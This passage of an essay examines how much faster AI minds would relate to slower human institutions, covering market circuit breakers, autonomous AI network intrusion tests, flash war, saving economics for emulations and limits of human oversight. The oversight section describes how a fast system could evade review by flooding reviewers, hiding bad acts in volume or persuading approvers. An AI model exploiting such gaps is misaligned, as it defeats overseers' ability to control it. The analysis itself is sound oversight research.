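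By then there were few real buyers left, and the price fell 1.7% in those 14 seconds. At 2:45 and 28 seconds, the Chicago exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, as they were set to do when pending orders would push the price too far at once. Buyers came back during the pause, and when trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

The five-second pause was barely long enough for a person to notice that something was wrong. But five seconds is a very long time in a market where firms win races by microseconds, and the pause gave other programs and a few quick humans time to place orders. It worked because it broke the loop in which selling led to faster selling, so nobody had to work out what was going on.

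But the pause covered only the futures. Shares kept falling for a couple of minutes, and a few, such as those of the consulting firm Accenture, briefly traded for one cent. The rule for halting the whole stock market required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which dropped only about 9% before recovering most of the loss. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their level just before the crash. Anyone who had bought Accenture shares for a cent therefore gained nothing, although purchases at a 50% discount still stood.

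American regulators have since added trading pauses for single shares and lowered the threshold for halting the whole market to a 7% fall. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide rule stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days. These rules, called circuit breakers, are an obvious model for controlling fast AI systems.

A badly designed circuit breaker can give investors a new reason to act first. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading if the market fell 5% and closed it for the day if the fall reached 7%. On the rule's fourth day, investors who were afraid of being locked in sold as soon as they could, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

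Batch auctions might prevent some crashes from starting. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) argued that batching would attract more offers at each price, so a sudden order would move the market less. That sounds right for small crashes, but it is less clear that batching would have helped in the 2010 crash, when a very large seller was selling regardless of price and most of the buyers had left.

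### Cyberattacks

A theft of files is harder to reverse than a share trade. The owner can't make the thief forget what the files contain, and investigators may take months to identify the thief, if they ever do. A quick intruder can therefore often meet both parts of the condition.

The best recent evidence on how quickly an AI could break into a network comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026). The institute had OpenAI's models try to break into a simulated company network with no human help and their cyber safeguards switched off. Unlike the institute's earlier tests, this one had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs it completed, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs.

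Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports a fastest run of 5 hours and 18 minutes, which cost about $50. The same model's median successful run cost $168, so it probably took much longer. Still, a five-hour attack that started at midnight would end before most office workers arrived.

Nobody was watching the network during the test, so we don't know whether a security team would have noticed the intruder in the first hour and cut it off. The network was also smaller than most companies', and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. However, the institute thinks the models could do more than this test required.

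Ability mattered more than speed here. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which Cerebras runs at 750 tokens per second, failed every time. The institute says Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. If it needed more time, running it faster would have helped, but a better model was enough.

Defenders can do much of their work before an attack by finding and fixing flaws in their software. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its models to look for flaws in important software. The company keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, the security firm VulnCheck found that the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers.

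The gap between flaws found and flaws fixed is growing. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic has added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. People cause most of the delay. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic said it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had checked only about 6,000 by hand. The volunteers who maintain much of this software must then recheck each report, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything.

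The figures make things look worse than they are, because many of the findings don't give attackers a way in. VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not security flaws. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 officially catalogued flaws and knows of only two that attackers have used. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger leaves out any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

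A software fix protects only the people who install it. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017. The attack came in May, spread around the world in a day and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The victims had had eight weeks to install the fix, but many had put it off for ordinary reasons, such as old machines that nobody dared to update.

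Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects this difference to favour attackers. He argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker who breaks a stranger's computer by mistake loses very little, while a hospital that lets an AI system rewrite its software overnight may be left with no working scanners.

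That September article noted that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates and that nobody had yet seen a matching rise in attacks. By late November, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the NCSC had seen one. The attackers were using AI to exploit only known weaknesses, but faster and more cheaply, so an organisation that installs updates promptly should still be fairly safe from most of these attacks.

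Faster discovery might eventually help defenders more than attackers. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in a speech that AI is also allowing people to find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A program contains a limited number of flaws, and attackers can't use the ones its makers have removed. The period before repairs catch up is dangerous, and at 15 fixes in two months it could be long.

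### Flash war

Some military analysts fear that automated weapons could produce something like the flash crash. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, calls this a "flash war". Suppose two countries each have armed drones along a disputed border, programmed to respond immediately to any attack. One drone mistakes a sudden turn by a drone from the other side for an attack and fires. The other side's drones fire back, more drones join in, and within a minute both countries have casualties, before either government has made a decision.

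A flash war would be much harder to stop than a flash crash. The exchange in Chicago could pause trading for everybody at once because it ran the market, but nobody has that authority over two opposing armies, and nobody could undo the results the next day. Rival governments could agree on limits beforehand, perhaps through the UN talks on autonomous weapons, but each would want to be sure that the other's drones had the same limits.

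No flash war has happened, but automated defences have already left people very little time to think. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a missile heading for the battery, and the operators had about sixty seconds to decide whether to fire. They checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft and got no reply, probably because the jet's equipment had failed.

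A mind at k = 1,000 would have had the equivalent of nearly 17 hours to think in that minute, and might have noticed that the track also fitted a returning jet. But the battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so it relied on a neighbouring unit for information about nearby aircraft. A better radio would probably have been a more reliable way to save the crew than faster thinking.

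Human slowness is sometimes a safeguard. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five. An automatic response would have been much faster, but it would have been a response to a false alarm caused by sunlight on high clouds.

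### Forces that can wait

How quickly a government needs to act on a warning depends on what it would lose by waiting. Suppose a country loses nothing if there is peace, 20 if it strikes first, because the enemy can barely hit back, and 100 if the enemy strikes first. If the country thinks the enemy will attack with probability p, it loses 100 × p on average by waiting, so striking first is better whenever p is above 20%. The enemy can make the same calculation, which gives each side a further reason to fear the other.

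If both sides' weapons would survive an attack, striking first also brings terrible retaliation, with a loss of, say, 95. Striking first then makes sense only if p is above 95%. A doubtful radar signal is no longer a good reason to fire, and the country can wait to find out whether the signal is real.

Missile submarines are the best example of such a force. Britain has kept at least one on patrol at all times since 1969. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the submarine commanders, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander might open it days after the attack. An enemy that thought a million times faster than the prime minister would gain nothing from that speed, because the prime minister has already decided what to do and the enemy can't find the submarine.

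A first strike also has to destroy all its targets at about the same time. If an attacker had a 90% chance of sinking each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 35% chance of sinking all ten. Fast analysis of sonar and satellite data might improve the odds, but quiet submarines are very hard to detect, and analysis can't find a sound that no microphone has picked up. A new kind of sensor is probably the greater danger. Fast minds might help to invent one, but somebody would still have to build it and put it in the ocean.

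Missiles in fixed silos are different because an enemy knows where they are. An American president who wanted to launch them before incoming missiles arrived might have ten minutes or less to decide. An adviser at k = 1,000 could do about a week of thinking in those ten minutes, but would have only the same few minutes of radar data to study. A government can reduce this pressure much more by relying on submarines, which don't have to fire before the incoming missiles land.

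Submarines protect a country against an attack that would destroy it, but not against smaller losses. No government would fire a nuclear missile because someone had disabled one of its satellites or seized an empty island overnight. A fast attacker could carry out a series of such acts, each too small to justify a war and finished before the other side could respond. It could also use cyberattacks that nobody can trace, so the victim wouldn't know whom to retaliate against. To deter these attacks, a slower country needs smaller penalties that it would be willing to use, such as sanctions, and investigators who can find out who was responsible.

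## Who gains when interest and rent accrue in calendar time

Waiting can also earn money. A bank adds interest once a year and a tenant pays rent once a month, however much the owner thinks in between. To a mind at k = 1,000, those payments are very far apart, so slow people may do better as investors than fast minds.

### Two kinds of income

Employers pay for work, so a faster mind earns more per calendar year. Suppose an emulation earns £10,000 per subjective year and spends £8,000 of it on hardware, energy and cooling. (Hanson expects competition to push nearly all wages to within about a factor of four of these costs.) At human speed it has £2,000 a year left. At k = 1,000 it earns £10 million per calendar year and has £2 million left after costs, but that has to last a thousand subjective years, so it still has only £2,000 for each one.

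Interest accrues in calendar time, so at an interest rate r, a mind running k times faster than a human earns only r/k on its savings per subjective year. A human with £1 million in the bank at 5% gets £50,000 a year. An emulation running 1,000 times faster gets £50 per subjective year from the same account, or about 14p per subjective day. Rent from a field or a flat works the same way.

To retire and live on interest, the emulation needs savings of k × £8,000 ÷ r to cover its running costs. At 5% interest, that is £160,000 at human speed, £160 million at a thousand times human speed (k = 1,000), and £160 at a thousandth of human speed.

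Speed does help with earning the money. If the emulation at k = 1,000 saves £500 of its spare £2,000 each subjective year, it saves £500,000 per calendar year, while a human with the same pay and habits saves £500. Fast workers could therefore build up a lot of capital if they were willing to leave it unspent.

### The saving rule

Let q be an emulation's rate of pure time preference, meaning its discount rate per subjective year. If it lives k subjective years per calendar year and, like a person, judges a delay by the subjective time that passes, it discounts at kq per calendar year.

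Suppose it is deciding whether to spend £1 now or save it for t calendar years.

1. The saved pound grows to exp(rt) pounds.
2. The emulation lives through kt subjective years in the meantime, so it values spending at the end of the wait at exp(−kqt) of the same spending now.
3. Saving is therefore worth exp((r − kq)t) times as much as spending, which is more than 1 only if r is greater than kq.

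An emulation that follows this rule increases its spending at a rate of (r − kq) ÷ θ per calendar year, where θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its appeal. In the simplest case, θ is 1 and the emulation has no wages. It then spends a fraction kq of its wealth each calendar year, and its wealth grows at r − kq. If r = 5% and q = 1%, any emulation with k above 5 runs down its wealth.

| k | Discount rate per calendar year | What happens to its wealth | £1 million after ten calendar years |
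|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | doubles every 17 years | £1.49 million |
| 5 | 5% | stays level | £1 million |
| 10 | 10% | halves every 14 years | £607,000 |
| 100 | 100% | halves every 9 months | £75 |
| 1,000 | 1,000% | halves every 25 days | nothing |

The mind at k = 1,000 isn't reckless for spending half its inheritance in 25 days, because those days are 70 years of its life. Few people would call someone a spendthrift for taking that long. The mind also has little to gain from saving. If it put £1,000 aside at the start of a career of three subjective centuries, it would have £1,015 at the end.

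### Ramsey's two classes

The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey ended a 1928 paper on saving with the guess that differences in patience would split people into two classes. The thrifty would have everything they could want, and everyone else would have just enough to live on. His argument covered only an economy that had already reached equilibrium.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved that when households cannot borrow and the economy is in a steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, went further and showed that from any starting point, there comes a date after which only the most patient household owns anything.

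This happens through the interest rate. While capital is scarce, it earns a high return, so even fairly impatient households save. As capital accumulates, the return falls below the discount rate of the most impatient household, which starts spending its savings, then below that of the next most impatient, and so on. The return settles at the discount rate of the most patient household, the only one still willing to hold capital.

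If humans and emulations both have q = 1%, then in calendar time humans discount at 1% a year and emulations at k = 1,000 discount at 1,000%. Humans are the more patient household, so they end up with the capital, and the emulations keep only their wages. The humans' lack of jobs doesn't change this outcome. Mitra and Sorger remark that letting households supply different amounts of labour would add nothing interesting.

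By this reasoning, Ramsey's result favors slower minds, but humans wouldn't be the slowest. A retired emulation running at a thousandth of human speed would discount at 0.001% a year, and in the very long run it would end up with the humans' capital as well. At 5% interest, its fortune would double relative to a human's only about every 69 years, while a fast emulation could lose most of its money in a season.

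The proofs also leave out some features that an economy of emulations would have. Mitra and Sorger assume a fixed number of households that live for ever and foresee all future prices. In versions of the model where time moves in steps, wealth can cycle or move chaotically, and in some examples impatient households never quite lose their capital. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, let new people keep arriving with no wealth. They find that less patient people may also hold capital in the long run, depending on the circumstances. Emulations can copy themselves in minutes, so their economy would have many newcomers with no wealth.

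### When interest stops falling

In Becker's model, capital eventually earns less because people have to work with it. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, give the example of hammers, which keep losing value once there are more of them than hands to swing them. In the past, accumulating capital therefore lowered interest and raised wages, which kept inequality in check. They accept the usual criticism of the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inherited wealth tends to outgrow everything else, but they think the claim will be right once AI and robots can do all the work, because capital will then no longer need human workers.

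Ramsey's result changes slightly if the interest rate stays constant instead of falling. The economist Takashi Hayashi notes that households then split into a group whose wealth shrinks towards nothing and a group whose wealth grows without limit. Anyone with a discount rate below the interest rate can keep getting richer, even though the most patient pull further ahead.

Trammell and Patel expect the future to belong to people who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. They treat AI systems as property, so the contest they describe is between human families. If fast minds could own property too, any that were as impatient per subjective year as people are would be at a disadvantage in both saving and long-term commitment.

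Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that this argument assumes an extreme case, in which capital grows without limit. For that to happen, the return on capital after wear and tear must forever stay above the return savers demand for delaying spending, perhaps 3–5% a year. Any bottleneck in land or energy could bring the return on capital down. Capital's share of income might then rise from its historical 20–40% to 60% or 70% and stop there.

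Albrecht also points out that the technical progress behind machines replacing workers makes last year's machines obsolete. A computer chip loses value when a better one comes out, even if it still works. Fast designers would make this worse for slow owners. If engineers at k = 1,000 bring out a better chip every month, a human who buys £1,000 worth of chips and rents them out for £200 a month may have collected only £800 by the time nobody wants them. Hanson expects capital to become less durable for this reason. A human would be safer owning a share of the firm that keeps replacing the chips than owning the chips themselves.

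### Doubling every month

In Hanson's economy, which doubles every month or so, capital keeps earning a high return because labour never runs short. This is the most extreme case of its kind. Hanson says in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016) that asset values should double about as fast as the economy.

Twelve doublings multiply an investment by 2^12, or 4,096. A human who put £1,000 into a broad fund would have about £4.1 million after one calendar year. If the age of emulations lasted two years, the upper end of Hanson's estimate, she would have £16.8 billion.

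To an emulation at k = 1,000, the same economy would seem to grow very slowly, doubling about every 83 subjective years, or 0.8% per subjective year. At that rate, an emulation might reasonably see little reason to invest. The world economy today doubles about every 15 years, as Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show, which is nearly six times as fast for the people living in it.

Monthly doubling is equivalent to a continuous interest rate of 832% a year, so under the saving rule with q = 1%, the break-even speed is k = 832. A typical emulation is slightly faster, so its spending would halve its capital in about five months, or 410 subjective years. Its share of the economy would halve every 25 days.

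If everything else has also grown 4,096-fold, the human's £4.1 million is the same fraction of the economy as her original savings were. She is better off only if the economy produces more of what she wants. In the comments on Caplan's 2016 Econlib review, Hanson told a reader that emulations would mostly produce what they need to subsist, such as computers, energy and cooling. They could presumably make her a very good dinner cheaply. But if she wants a house by the sea, she has to outbid other humans whose savings have also grown 4,096-fold.

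Hanson also expects wages to make up a larger share of income, which would normally be bad for investors. But emulations would pay much of their wages to the owners of their hardware, so investors would still get a lot of the money.

It is harder to judge how much landowners would gain. The supply of land is fixed, so rents should rise as the economy grows. But emulations would crowd into a few cities, and owners of distant farmland would gain very little. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of world income goes to owners of land and other natural resources, and they expect this figure to stay low until machines start to fill the planet. Until then, shares in firms look like a better investment than land, except for land in those few cities.

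All these sums depend on monthly doubling, which Caplan considers absurd. He expects zoning, scarce materials and other bottlenecks to slow growth, and would be amazed if emulations even doubled the economy's present growth rate. At double today's rate, £1,000 would become about £1,100 in a year. Fast minds would still earn almost nothing on their savings per subjective year, but humans would no longer get rich by waiting.

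### Political risk runs at the speed of the fast

A human investor earns interest in calendar time, but her risk of losing the investment may depend on how much subjective time passes for the emulations. If emulations run k times as fast as humans and the chance of confiscation or collapse is s per subjective year, she faces a risk of about ks per calendar year. On average, her investment grows only if the annual interest rate r is greater than ks.

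With monthly doubling and k = 1,000, confiscations therefore have to be rarer than one every 120 subjective years. That seems possible, since some countries have protected property for longer. At 5% interest, they have to be rarer than one every 20,000 subjective years. That is nearly twice as long as people have been farming, and no legal system has protected property for that long.

Caplan's figure is a 40% chance of expropriation per calendar year. At that rate, a human who invests £1,000 for a year at 5% interest would have £630 on average. If the money doubled every month instead, the average would be about £2.5 million.

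However, averages are a poor guide to any one person's outcome. Suppose confiscation comes once every 500 subjective years on average. After two calendar years, £1,000 would still be worth an average of about £307 million, but only because 2% of investors would have £16.8 billion each. The other 98% would have no money left and no jobs to return to.

A sensible investor would take some money out early. After the first month, she could sell half her shares to recover her original £1,000 and spend it on food and a well. This would protect her against a crash in the emulations' stock market, but not against a government seizing the well.

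Owners who plan to wait a very long time have often lost to a sudden change of regime. For centuries, Muslim families set up endowments called waqfs to support their descendants forever. Egypt's new military rulers abolished family waqfs in September 1952, less than two months after taking power. At k = 1,000, two months of politics would take about an hour and a half, and the family might learn of the change only after it had happened.

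### Fast minds that can wait

The saving rule works against fast minds only if they are impatient in subjective time. To be as patient in calendar time as a human with q = 1%, a mind at k = 1,000 needs q = 0.001%, which means valuing something a thousand subjective years away at 99% of what the same thing is worth today. Few people are that patient about their own consumption, but many care about goals for which the calendar date matters more than how long the wait feels, such as leaving money to a grandchild or finishing a cathedral.

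An AI system that isn't a copy of a brain might not be impatient at all. If a developer trained one to make an endowment as large as possible by the year 2100, it would have no reason to spend the money sooner, whatever speed it ran at. Trammell and Patel add that AI systems may be able to commit themselves to a policy much more easily than people can. Such a system would save as patiently as any human while earning wages a thousand times faster.

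Ramsey's result also depends on the most patient owner rather than the average one. If 999 of Hanson's thousand clans spend everything they earn and one saves for the long run, the saver can buy what the others sell. Clans are good candidates for long-run saving because Hanson expects them to handle members' finances together and to outlast any one copy's career. He also expects indefinite lifespans to let wealth differences build up.

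An impatient emulation could more easily skip the wait by saving a copy of itself to disk, leaving £1,000 in a fund and arranging for someone to restart the copy a year later. Under Hanson's assumptions, the copy would wake up with £4.1 million, having experienced no delay. In effect k = 0 for that year, so its discount rate is also zero. A human can't skip the year and has to pay for food throughout it.

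However, the sleeper's colleagues would have lived another thousand years by the time it woke, so its skills would be out of date and most of its friends would have retired or changed beyond recognition. It would also have to trust somebody to guard the disk and the account. Still, an emulation with savings and a dull job might well take the risk. Anyone who can afford to live slowly can earn interest in calendar time, and emulations have more ways to live slowly than humans do.

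### Short loans

Borrowers pay interest by the calendar, which helps fast minds a great deal. Suppose an inventor borrows £1 million at 5% a year for equipment to do ten years of work, nearly all of it thinking. A human would owe £629,000 in interest by the end. An inventor who thinks 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000) would finish in under four days and owe £500.

The lender loses nothing, because she can lend the same million about a hundred times a year and still collect £50,000. But a fast mind with very little wealth can control many machines for as long as it needs them. That weakens the conclusion that slow owners would hold the power, because they might receive a fair rent for their machines while fast tenants decided what to build.

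Physical work removes most of this advantage. If the inventor also waits six months for a builder, the interest at 5% rises to about £25,000. In Hanson's economy, the debt would grow 64-fold in those six months, so nobody would finance the project unless it promised to return at least that much. Even there, a few days of pure thought would add only about 9% to the debt.

Borrowing to cover living expenses is more dangerous. At 5% interest, an emulation at k = 1,000 could borrow £1,000 for a hundred subjective years and owe only £5 in interest. If it discounts at 1% per subjective year, it will want to borrow as much as anyone will lend. Becker's model rules out such borrowing, so his impatient households at least keep their wages. According to Mitra and Sorger, the economist Truman Bewley studied an economy without that limit in 1982 and found that everyone except the most patient eventually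 consumes nothing. By then they have promised all their future earnings to their creditors.

*Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* looks at a case in between, where households may borrow against their next two periods' wages. In one of its examples, the economy alternates between two states forever.

Real lenders would stop well before an emulation had nothing left, since an emulation that can't pay for its hardware can't work. If wages were close to running costs, there would also be little income to lend against. Clans, which Hanson expects to be liable for their members, would probably owe the larger debts. A human who held a clan's debts would have a claim on the work of millions of very capable people, as long as a court would enforce it.

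### Owning and controlling

Caplan thinks humans in Hanson's scenario would be in charge. He asks readers to imagine that foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing. He says nobody would call them marginalised, even if none of them sat on a company's board.

Hanson replied to another reader of the review by asking how much control shareholders have over public companies today. Small shareholders have very little. They can vote once a year and sell their shares, but managers run the company the rest of the time. For managers at k = 1,000, a thousand subjective years would pass between annual meetings, so even a majority owner would have trouble using her votes. She would keep more control by holding debts and short leases, because managers who need her to renew them next week have to keep her happy now.

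### People with nothing to invest

People with no savings gain nothing from a return that multiplies savings by 4,096. Hanson says that humans without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. How much they need in savings depends heavily on the interest rate. Suppose someone without a job needs £1,500 at the start of each month. At 5% a year, she needs savings of roughly £360,000 to live on the interest. If her savings double every month, she needs £3,000.

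Someone who starts just below that line, with £2,900, can't pay her bills in the fifth month. A neighbour who starts with £3,100 and spends the same amount has £412,600 after a year. A gift of £100 at the start would have prevented the first woman's shortfall, but by the fifth month she would need £1,600. Her neighbour could just afford either gift, but would then have nothing to spare.

Many people would start with little or no wealth on which to earn interest or rent. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Trammell and Patel think the income Gini might settle at about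 0.95 if all income came from capital and everyone had the same saving rate and earned the same interest rate. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

Poorer people also tend to own assets that are less likely to benefit from rapid growth. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mostly their own homes, which provide housing but contribute nothing to a robot factory. The firms likely to grow fastest are often private companies that ordinary savers can't buy into.

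The same goes for countries. For the past 75 years or so, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, largely by bringing in equipment and better methods for workers who had been short of both. Poor countries can no longer catch up this way when nobody needs the workers. A country's income would then depend mainly on how much capital it had at the start, and a family that had spent its fortune could never earn another.

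Governments could share the gains by taxing capital, as Trammell and Patel recommend. Albrecht objects that while people still have jobs, a capital tax lowers their wages, because firms invest less in the equipment that makes workers productive. This objection matters much less in Hanson's scenario, where humans have no wages to lose.

Investors moving their money abroad is a bigger problem, and fast growth makes it worse. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital, and one raises its tax. Investors can't easily move a factory, but they can build all the new ones in the other country. Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the other after around a decade at 5% interest, and in less than a year at 100%. With monthly doubling it would take about 18 days, so a parliament that wanted to tax the new wealth would need an agreement with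 other countries before the growth began.

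## Whether slower humans can oversee faster systems

People who supervise a fast system have to check its work as quickly as the system produces it, whereas a parliament can at least choose when to start negotiating a tax. If the supervisors fall behind, the system may cause harm through actions that nobody has checked.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Overseers monitor the system and intervene when something looks wrong, so they must be able to recognise a problem and act on it. Without that ability, they are responsible for preventing harm but have only the illusion of control. A speed gap can create this illusion even for competent people with a stop button, because the harm may be done before they can read about the problem.

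People can oversee a faster AI system by approving every act, blocking acts until somebody approves them, checking a sample of its acts, halting it when something goes wrong, or having other AI systems monitor it. The speed gap affects each method differently.

### Approving every act

Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions an hour, such as sending a payment or changing a file, and a person needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would require about 833 people working at once. To keep this up day and night, the system's owner would need about 3,500 employees, each working 40 hours a week.

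A single mind at k = 1,000 can produce this much work if each act takes it six subjective minutes. In general, the number of reviewers that one fast mind needs is

k × (time to check an act ÷ time to perform it)

with both times measured at human speed. Full review is therefore practical when checking is far easier than doing. If a person needs an hour to work out a forgotten password but two seconds to see whether it opens the file, one reviewer can keep up with a mind at k = 1,000. But checking that a contract is fair may take nearly as long as writing it.

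If the owner hires one reviewer instead of 833, the fast mind spends nearly all its time waiting. During each five-minute check, it could do work that would take a person 83 hours. It completes 12 acts an hour, while a person working under the same reviewer would complete between five and six. The fast mind therefore completes only 2.2 times as many acts as the person, despite working a thousand times faster.

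The obvious temptation is to check faster. Twenty reviewers who had to approve all 10,000 acts would have 7.2 seconds for each.

### Rushed approvals

Reports from the war in Gaza describe approvals almost that quick. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, wrote in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to propose people as bombing targets. One officer said he had spent about twenty seconds on each target before approving it, mostly to check that the person was a man. The sources said the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

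If the officers' account is right, the check could catch only one kind of mistake, because a quick look may establish that someone is a man but not that he belongs to an armed group. The officers described pressure from superiors who kept asking for more targets, not from a faster enemy. Once a machine could supply thousands of targets, human judgement was the slowest step left.

People tend to accept a machine's suggestions even when they have plenty of time, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched gauges in a simple flight simulation, and some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, its users missed the problem 41% of the time. Students with the same gauges but no aid missed 3%.

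Experience helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but even experts miss many of them. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the AI rating was right, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time, and the most experienced did only slightly better. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

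Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and says that overseers should be able to stay aware of automation bias. Being aware of the bias may not help much, since a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

Human oversight probably weakens as systems improve. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 experts, found that operators review an agent's work less critically as it proves useful, and gradually give it authority they never meant to give. This is partly sensible, because after 500 good suggestions the next one is probably good. But it leaves reviewers least alert and least practised when the agent makes a serious mistake.

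### When output doubled

The best measurements of what happens to review when work speeds up come from software, where programmers usually ask a colleague to check each change before adding it to a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026 at a single company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output within a year by using AI. By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of new changes as written by AI.

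Reviewers could not keep up, even though each handled about twice as many changes as before. The share of changes reviewed by a human colleague fell from 89% to 68%, and approvals without comments roughly doubled. A developer who used to make 100 changes, 11 of them without human review, was now making 200, about 64 of them without human review.

Yet He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later undid, or in later fixes. This is good evidence that a company can sometimes cut back human review without obvious damage. The old reviews may have caught little, or the automated reviewers, which soon checked more changes than people did, may have caught the same mistakes.

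The result is less reassuring than it looks, because the same failure rate on twice as many changes means twice as many bad changes a month. Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody has noticed, and a security flaw can sit in a program for years. And this company paid for unlimited AI tools and encouraged people to experiment, so conditions there were unusually favorable.

Open-source projects show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects run by 224 organisations. For changes with no trace of AI, the share that another person reviewed stayed at about 80%. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but weighting the figures by contributor removed that gap. The clearest drop was among people who run fleets of agents, from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Because their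 share was already well below 80% before such agents were in use, the agents explain only part of the difference.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted code changes closed without explicit review. Developers with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than the project's core members did.

### Blocking by default

Anyone who requires approvals also has to decide what happens when nobody answers in time. Twenty reviewers who take five minutes per check can review 240 acts an hour. If a system proposes 10,000 acts an hour and unanswered requests are approved by default, the other 9,760 go ahead unseen, and the system could hide something by producing more work. Blocking unanswered requests makes those acts wait. The reviewers are no faster, but their slowness then delays whoever wants the work done instead of endangering whoever it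 might harm.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies this principle to the training of new models. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, would apply it to agents already in use. Each agent would have a named owner and an expiry date, and would stop on that date unless someone renewed it. They mention a survey in which 82% of organisations found unapproved agents running, but a seller of control tools commissioned the survey, and they treat the figure as rough.

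A weaker version gives the system some time before the block applies. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a process that has set off a security alert unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. For a mind at k = 1,000, those 30 minutes would be about three subjective weeks in which it could continue.

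Blocking by default works poorly when there are many acts to review. After eight hours, about 78,000 acts would be waiting for the twenty reviewers, who would need another 325 hours to clear them. Their employer would soon press them to check faster, and they would go back to approving each act in seconds. The method suits rare decisions, such as whether to continue a training run.

It also gives a fast mind a reason to persuade the person who approves its requests. While a reviewer spends five minutes on one request, a mind at k = 1,000 has 83 hours of thinking time to work on the wording of the next. Vinge's prisoner escaped by giving advice, and a request for approval can also contain advice.

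### Checking a sample

The same twenty reviewers could instead let everything go ahead and check 240 acts an hour at random, or 2.4% of the total. If m of the 10,000 acts are bad, the chance that the reviewers see at least one is about

1 − (1 − 0.024)^m

| Bad acts in the hour | Chance of catching at least one | The same, if reviewers recognise only half of those they see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 1.2% |
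| 10 | 22% | 11% |
| 30 | 52% | 30% |
| 100 | 91% | 70% |

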